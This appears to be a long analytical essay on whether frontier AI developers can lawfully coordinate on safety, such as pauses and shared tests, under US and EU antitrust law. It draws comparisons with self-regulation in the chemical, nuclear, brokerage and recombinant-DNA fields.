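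A 2004 amendment gives standards bodies similar protection if their procedures are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might qualify, but the amendment doesn't protect the companies that take part, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face triple damages.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also used to have guidelines describing collaborations they would normally not challenge, but they withdrew them in December 2024. They began an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and took comments until May, but had not issued one by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article. In its comment, the International Center for Law & Economics argued that the main harm from this uncertainty is invisible because it consists of collaborations that companies never start. The centre proposed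 leniency for research collaborations with up to 25 per cent of a market, but the three largest American developers together probably have more than that.

European Union law has a similar structure. Article 101(1) of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and Article 101(3) exempts some agreements whose benefits are large enough, if consumers share those benefits and the restrictions are necessary. The rules cover foreign companies with customers in the EU. The maximum fine is 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, more than three times the maximum for a developer of general-purpose models under the AI Act.

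Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined 14 forms of cooperation between AI companies under EU law and concluded that none should raise serious problems if companies structure it carefully. That includes being careful about what they tell one another, because European officials can bring a case over an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) makes this point in discussing pricing software.

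### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

A developer takes little legal risk when it tells a rival about a vulnerability. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, as distinct from information about prices, output or business plans. Congress added an exemption for this sharing in 2015. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis from October 2026, finds that warnings about flaws in AI models can resemble such sharing. Felstead thinks the 2015 exemption might already cover some of them but would prefer Congress to make this explicit.

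The legal risk depends partly on what the companies tell each other. Company A can send company B a prompt that gets past the filters on both companies' models. If A adds that it will postpone its next release until March to fix the problem, B learns how long it will have the market to itself. B does not need that information to protect its customers, and a plaintiff could use the disclosure as evidence of collusion.

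Adopting a common test is somewhat riskier, but the companies would have a good defence under the rule of reason. The test would help buyers compare the safety of products. Hua and Belfield regard responsible development as something AI companies compete on, and a common test could strengthen that competition if each company remained free to exceed the minimum.

Companies that write a safety test could design it so that their rivals fail. In 1982 the Supreme Court held an American engineering society liable after officials of a leading manufacturer used their positions on the society's safety committee to cast doubt on a competitor's boiler part. Developers could reduce the risk by having independent experts write the test and letting each company decide how to respond to the results.

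An agreement not to release models above a shared risk threshold is much harder to defend because it keeps products off the market. The Seoul commitments are legally safer because each company sets its own threshold rather than letting its competitors decide what it may sell.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examines a stronger scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger. Felstead compares three versions:

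- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, but the others may carry on.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct agreement. But one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- If the developers formally agree to pause together, a court might treat the agreement as a limit on output and find it illegal per se.

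An agreement to delay training carries the most legal risk, especially if no model has failed a test. Holland & Knight explain that a court could treat even an agreement on the pace of development as a limit on output. They say a court would look much more favourably on an agreement to fund safety research together if each company set its own timetable.

Good intentions may not make coordination lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition was dangerous. Developers who argue that a race between them would be unsafe are making a very similar argument.

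Courts sometimes make allowances for agreements among competitors. In a 1984 case about college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised games, because teams cannot run a league without agreeing on some things. Developers can train models without such agreements, so they would find it harder to get the same treatment. Felstead thinks a court might still be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside the market. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out whether a court agreed.

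He also points out that an effective pause needs commitments, notifications, verification and penalties, each of which would help a plaintiff prove an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's model implies that developers should learn quickly when a rival stops, but the reports used to inform them could also become evidence against them. A law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds would largely remove the problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

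### The dispute over a waiver

When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, he wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not need a waiver to work together on safety, Business Today reported.

The three companies and Amodei could both be right, because the companies were discussing safety standards, which existing law largely allows, while Amodei also wanted limits on the pace of development. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller describes the waiver as permission for competitors to discuss joint limits of that kind.

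The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was hostile to calls for an AI antitrust exemption. On 15 September he said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." A moat is business slang for anything that protects a company from competitors. His concern was that new regulations would make it harder to enter the market while an exemption let the companies already in it cooperate. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, a Reuters report, notes that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

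Two leading antitrust officials from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said existing law was enough to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law did not prohibit legitimate safety work. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse and proposed a way to structure safety talks without a waiver.

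The Justice Department was more accommodating. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", and Bloomberg reported that the department was considering guidance on AI safety. Developers can also ask the department to review a specific plan and say whether it would object. Neither guidance nor a favourable review would bind courts, state officials or private plaintiffs, though Mondaq notes that a court might find guidance persuasive.

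In October, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026). Some lawmakers were sceptical (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*). By early December, neither Congress nor the agencies appear to have granted an exemption or published the guidance. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether companies needed either. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised in September to invite frontier developers to discuss how the EU could support pacing, but this promise did not include an exemption.

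The White House's encouragement does not exempt developers from antitrust law. In 1940, oil companies accused of fixing prices told the Supreme Court that federal officials had known about their scheme and approved of it. The Court ruled that this gave them no immunity. The six signatories of the White House accord can probably discuss standards for internal controls without much risk. But if they used the same meetings to agree on when to start training their next models, the president's approval would not protect them from a lawsuit.

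### What an audit costs a small developer

Even a lawful standard can harm competition if small companies cannot afford to meet it. On 30 November, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposed law "regulatory capture", meaning an industry's leading companies shape regulation to suit themselves. In the Axios column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote him as saying that audits and the other requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He added that this was especially true of companies whose product is a single family of models, and that the plan would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use.

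Suppose that an annual audit costs $5 million whatever the size of the developer.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Annual revenue** | $50 billion | $50 million |
| **Audit cost** | $5 million | $5 million |
| **Share of revenue** | 0.01% | 10% |
| **Share if companies below $500 million are exempt** | 0.01% | 0% |

The small developer pays a thousand times as large a share of its revenue, which could wipe out its profit. It would pay even more if it sold 20 custom models that each needed an audit. At a tenth of the price per model, the audits would still cost $10 million, or 20 per cent of its revenue.

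In practice, a large developer's audit costs more because there are more staff, computers and training runs to check. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article, claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If that unconfirmed figure were right and typical, the large developer in the table would pay $200 million a year, or 0.4 per cent of its revenue. The small developer would still pay 25 times that share of its own revenue for its $5 million audit.

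The usual remedy is to exempt small companies. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He also said that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or spending. The last row of the table uses the $500 million threshold from his June proposal. A company just above that threshold would pay 1 per cent of its revenue, which is noticeable but unlikely to ruin it. Developers could also pay in proportion to revenue. If the two developers in the table split a $10 million bill that way, the small one would owe about $10,000.

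*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause, than on government approval. That would spare a small developer the cost of an audit. But a company worth $50 million cannot pay for a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst accidents.

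### Who counts as a frontier developer

Sacks's objection is partly about which developers the rules should cover. In October he wrote that some ideas in a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The draft set the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, which the EU also uses. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports Sacks as saying that leading models need about a hundred times as many.

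A fixed limit also covers more companies over time. A start-up that trains a model with 10<sup>24</sup> calculations this year and doubles the amount every year will pass the limit in four years, even if it is far behind the leaders. A second condition based on revenue or spending, as in Amodei's June proposal, would exempt most such companies.

However, exempting small companies may also exempt dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that put the best open-weight models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If that is right, a capability that justifies strict controls at OpenAI in January could be in a model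 anyone can download by June, perhaps from a developer too small for the rules to cover.

An audit threshold based on what a model can do would be fairer than one based on its developer's size. A small company whose model could carry out a serious cyberattack would need an audit, while a larger one selling a harmless translation model would not. But somebody would have to test small models to find the dangerous ones, and those tests would cost money too. A cheap initial test, followed by a full audit only for models that came close to the threshold, would keep most of the burden off small developers.

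Open-weight developers have a further reason to care who writes the definition. The planned Standards Authority would write its own definition, and 李 reports that the meaning of "frontier model" is still vague. Rules that sound neutral could exclude these developers. For example, requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model would disqualify all open-weight models, whether dangerous or not. Requiring them to show that a model remains safe after someone has tried to remove its safeguards would be demanding, but open-weight developers could at least try to do it.

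Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the safety concerns are "very genuinely held". But he sees a conflict of interest, because OpenAI and Anthropic are spending huge sums while cheaper open-weight models threaten their business.

The two motives can be hard to separate even in a single decision. In early 2026, Anthropic gave exclusive access to its Mythos Preview model to Project Glasswing, a consortium whose members used it to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. The restriction kept a powerful hacking tool away from criminals, but it also gave members a tool that their competitors could not buy. *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an analysis on the website ProMarket, according to which the arrangement might breach Section 1.

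Open membership would answer part of this objection. If any developer could join a standards body, see its drafts and appeal its decisions, the largest companies would find it harder to write rules that suited only themselves. The 2004 amendment already makes such procedures a condition of its legal protection. But a right to attend does little for a start-up that cannot spare an engineer for months of meetings or afford fees like the Frontier Model Forum's. To give small and open-weight developers real influence, a standards body would probably have to reserve votes for them and pay for some of their time.

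## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

Antitrust law makes it risky for an industry to punish its own members. The American chemical industry set up a safety programme in 1989 that punished almost nobody, and researchers have since measured whether it reduced pollution. Nuclear operators and stockbrokers formed bodies backed by a government regulator. Biologists paused some experiments in 1974 without setting up a body.

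| | Chemicals: Responsible Care | Nuclear power: INPO | Brokers: FINRA | Biology: 1974 moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who took part** | Members of a trade association | Every US nuclear operator | Nearly all US brokers who deal with the public | Biologists worldwide, by request |
| **Who checked** | The companies, then outside auditors from 2005 | Staff and engineers from other plants | FINRA's examiners | Nobody formally |
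| **What violators faced** | Expulsion in theory | Pressure from peers, higher premiums, suspension | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Disapproval from colleagues |
| **What stood behind it** | No dedicated regulator | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Securities and Exchange Commission | Public research funders |

### Chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry, and by 1990 only 14 per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of it, down from 30 per cent in 1980. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with the Responsible Care programme, which all its members had to adopt. The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices.

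The codes did not set targets. One required companies to keep reducing waste, but a company could comply by replacing a toxic solvent or using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but as of 2000 it had never done so.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used a government register of toxic emissions to test the programme. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of the same size in the same line of business.

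The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same business, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox found no sign that membership helped, but they are cautious about claiming that it made pollution worse, because the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between companies.

The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same period, so anyone who looked only at the total could have thought the programme a great success. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6 per cent fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017 but gives no comparison with companies outside the programme, so the association's recent figures call for the same caution.

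Members may have benefited from the programme whether or not they polluted less, so even a careless company could gain a good deal by joining. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned inspections than non-members.

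The best evidence for the programme is about accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A different statistical method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. The results may differ from those for pollution because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people.

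The association later addressed the most obvious weakness by making outside certification compulsory from 2005 and requiring every member to complete an audit by the end of 2007. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King welcomed the reforms and wrote that they seemed to be working.

Later studies that followed plants until 2010 do not support his optimism. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) used data on 821 plants to compare members' plants with others before and after the change, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

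*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, suggests two possible reasons. The first is that auditors certified a company's management system without holding the company to any level of emissions, so a company could pass with a sound procedure for setting goals even if the goals were modest. The second is that laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988, so the programme had less left to add.

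### Nuclear power

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the fullest study of INPO, takes its title from the operators' belief that a serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) continuously. INPO explains its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator. Its inspection teams combine permanent staff with engineers borrowed from other plants, and it expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. A maintenance manager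 might look for weaknesses at another company's plant and return with ideas for their own. The teams watch people at work and judge them against standards that often go beyond what the law requires.

INPO gives each plant a written report and a numerical rating, which it keeps from the public so that staff will speak frankly. But Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the operators' chief executives how every plant had scored. The executive whose plant scored lowest had to face peers whose businesses that plant was putting at risk.

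A bad rating also costs an operator money, because INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the operators own together, and the results affect what each member pays. The insurer provides essentially all the property insurance for American nuclear utilities, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), so an operator can't easily switch to another. The other operators have good reason to charge a careless plant more, because they would share the cost of an accident there.

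If a company still does not respond, INPO goes to its chief executive, then to its board, and can then suspend its membership. In 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the owner's management so strongly that its two most senior executives were gone within months. If a company does not report a breach of federal rules, INPO must make sure the NRC learns of it. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, attribute much of INPO's success to the NRC's presence in the background.

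INPO reports that accident rates among workers are near record lows and that plants run at over 93 per cent of capacity. These figures are limited evidence of INPO's effect, because every operator is a member, which leaves no outsiders to compare them with, and because the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Both INPO and the NRC missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid.

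### Stockbrokers

Demis Hassabis wants an AI standards body to resemble FINRA, which gets its power from a statute. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers' associations to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and regulate their members. Until 1983 a broker could choose not to join an association and deal directly with the SEC instead. Congress then made membership compulsory for nearly all firms that trade with the public. FINRA took over regulating these firms in 2007.

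FINRA is a private body funded by its member firms, but it has to submit its rules to the SEC, which can reject or change them. FINRA's examiners inspect firms' records, and its disciplinary panels can fine, suspend or expel firms and ban individuals from the industry. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, a record at the time, for failures that included giving customers false information. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

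In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body with the power to close a developer would probably face a similar challenge.

Critics say that FINRA is too gentle with the industry that pays for it and too slow to notice fraud. In 2009 a committee of its board found that FINRA had received several warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a $7 billion fraud, years before the authorities stopped him. FINRA also failed to catch Bernard Madoff, who had served on the board of its predecessor. The SEC missed both frauds for years too, so it is hard to put all the blame on self-regulation.

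A later study by the economists Egan, Matvos and Seru found that 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those who lost them found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA can expel people, but this does little to protect customers when FINRA leaves repeat offenders in business.

### Genetic engineering

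In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The first kind would have given bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The second would have put DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, into bacteria that could multiply and perhaps spread.

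Nobody enforced the moratorium, but Berg later recalled that scientists had observed it universally. It was fairly easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most of their leaders knew one another, and several of those who signed the letter were giving up work of their own. The pause was narrow and would last only until a conference could meet. A scientist who cheated would have gained little, because publishing the result would have revealed the violation.

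The moratorium did not stop secret work. The Soviet Union was then expanding a hidden biological weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Soviet scientists attended the conference, but their Western colleagues knew nothing about the programme.

About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975. They agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that depended on the risk. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants wanted some experiments to remain off limits.

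The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into rules in June 1976. Universities that broke them could lose their federal research money, which most could not do without. In 1981 the NIH withdrew grants from Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles who had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without approval. The rules did not cover private companies, although many said they would follow them. As evidence grew that most of the experiments were safe, the NIH relaxed the restrictions.

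### Features of the stronger cases

A shared threat is not enough to make self-regulation work. Chemical companies and nuclear operators both feared that a disaster at one company would damage all of them. But as King and Lenox point out, a trade association can protect an industry's reputation by changing public opinion instead of the industry's conduct.

Nuclear operators and brokers had much more to lose than chemical companies by ignoring their peers. A chemical company could leave its association and keep making chemicals, but a nuclear operator needs a government licence, and a broker that FINRA expels can no longer serve the public. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a US commission considered a similar institute for drilling and noted that oil companies also depend on government permission, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.

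What inspectors examine also seems to matter. INPO's teams watch how people run a reactor, while the chemical auditors mainly certified management systems. The White House accord of 2026 is closer to the chemical model, because its auditors will check whether a company's controls work as the company intended. Embedded evaluators with real access would be closer to INPO's teams. However, INPO had thorough inspections, financial pressure and a strong regulator, so its history can't show how well inspections would work alone.

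The biologists kept to their pause without inspections or penalties, but it lasted only seven months and covered a short list of experiments. Their example gives more hope for a brief pause on one dangerous kind of AI research than for a lasting limit on the whole industry.

### Where AI development differs

American AI developers do not need a licence to train a model, so an industry body could not threaten them with the loss of one. They also move much faster than the institutions described here. Almost two years passed between Berg's letter and the NIH rules. INPO has had more than four decades to refine its inspections of nuclear plants, which change slowly, whereas an AI evaluator may face a new model every few months.

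FINRA and INPO also each work mainly with one country's regulator, while leading AI developers are spread across several countries. The nuclear industry has partly addressed this problem through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators founded after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. WANO arranges peer reviews across borders, including at Chinese plants. But politics still hinders this cooperation. INPO says that American export controls have reduced what it can share abroad. INPO executive Jeff Place told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, that several utilities had moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre because of the war in Ukraine.

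Secrecy may be harder to overcome. For much of INPO's history, American utilities were regional monopolies, so engineers who visited another company's plant were rarely visiting a competitor. New reactor developers compete with each other and are more guarded. Place said that INPO was drawing up confidentiality agreements because some of them would not talk without one, and that it had had little contact with others. AI developers have at least as much to hide, and engineers visiting from a rival company would know what to look for.

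Being first also matters far more in AI than in running a power station, where an operator loses little if another plant restarts a week earlier. Biologists soon found that restraint is much harder when they are competing to be first. In early 1977, less than two years after Asilomar and less than a year after the new rules took effect, a team in San Francisco was competing with a Harvard group to clone the gene for rat insulin. The team used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the clones and repeated the work with approved material.
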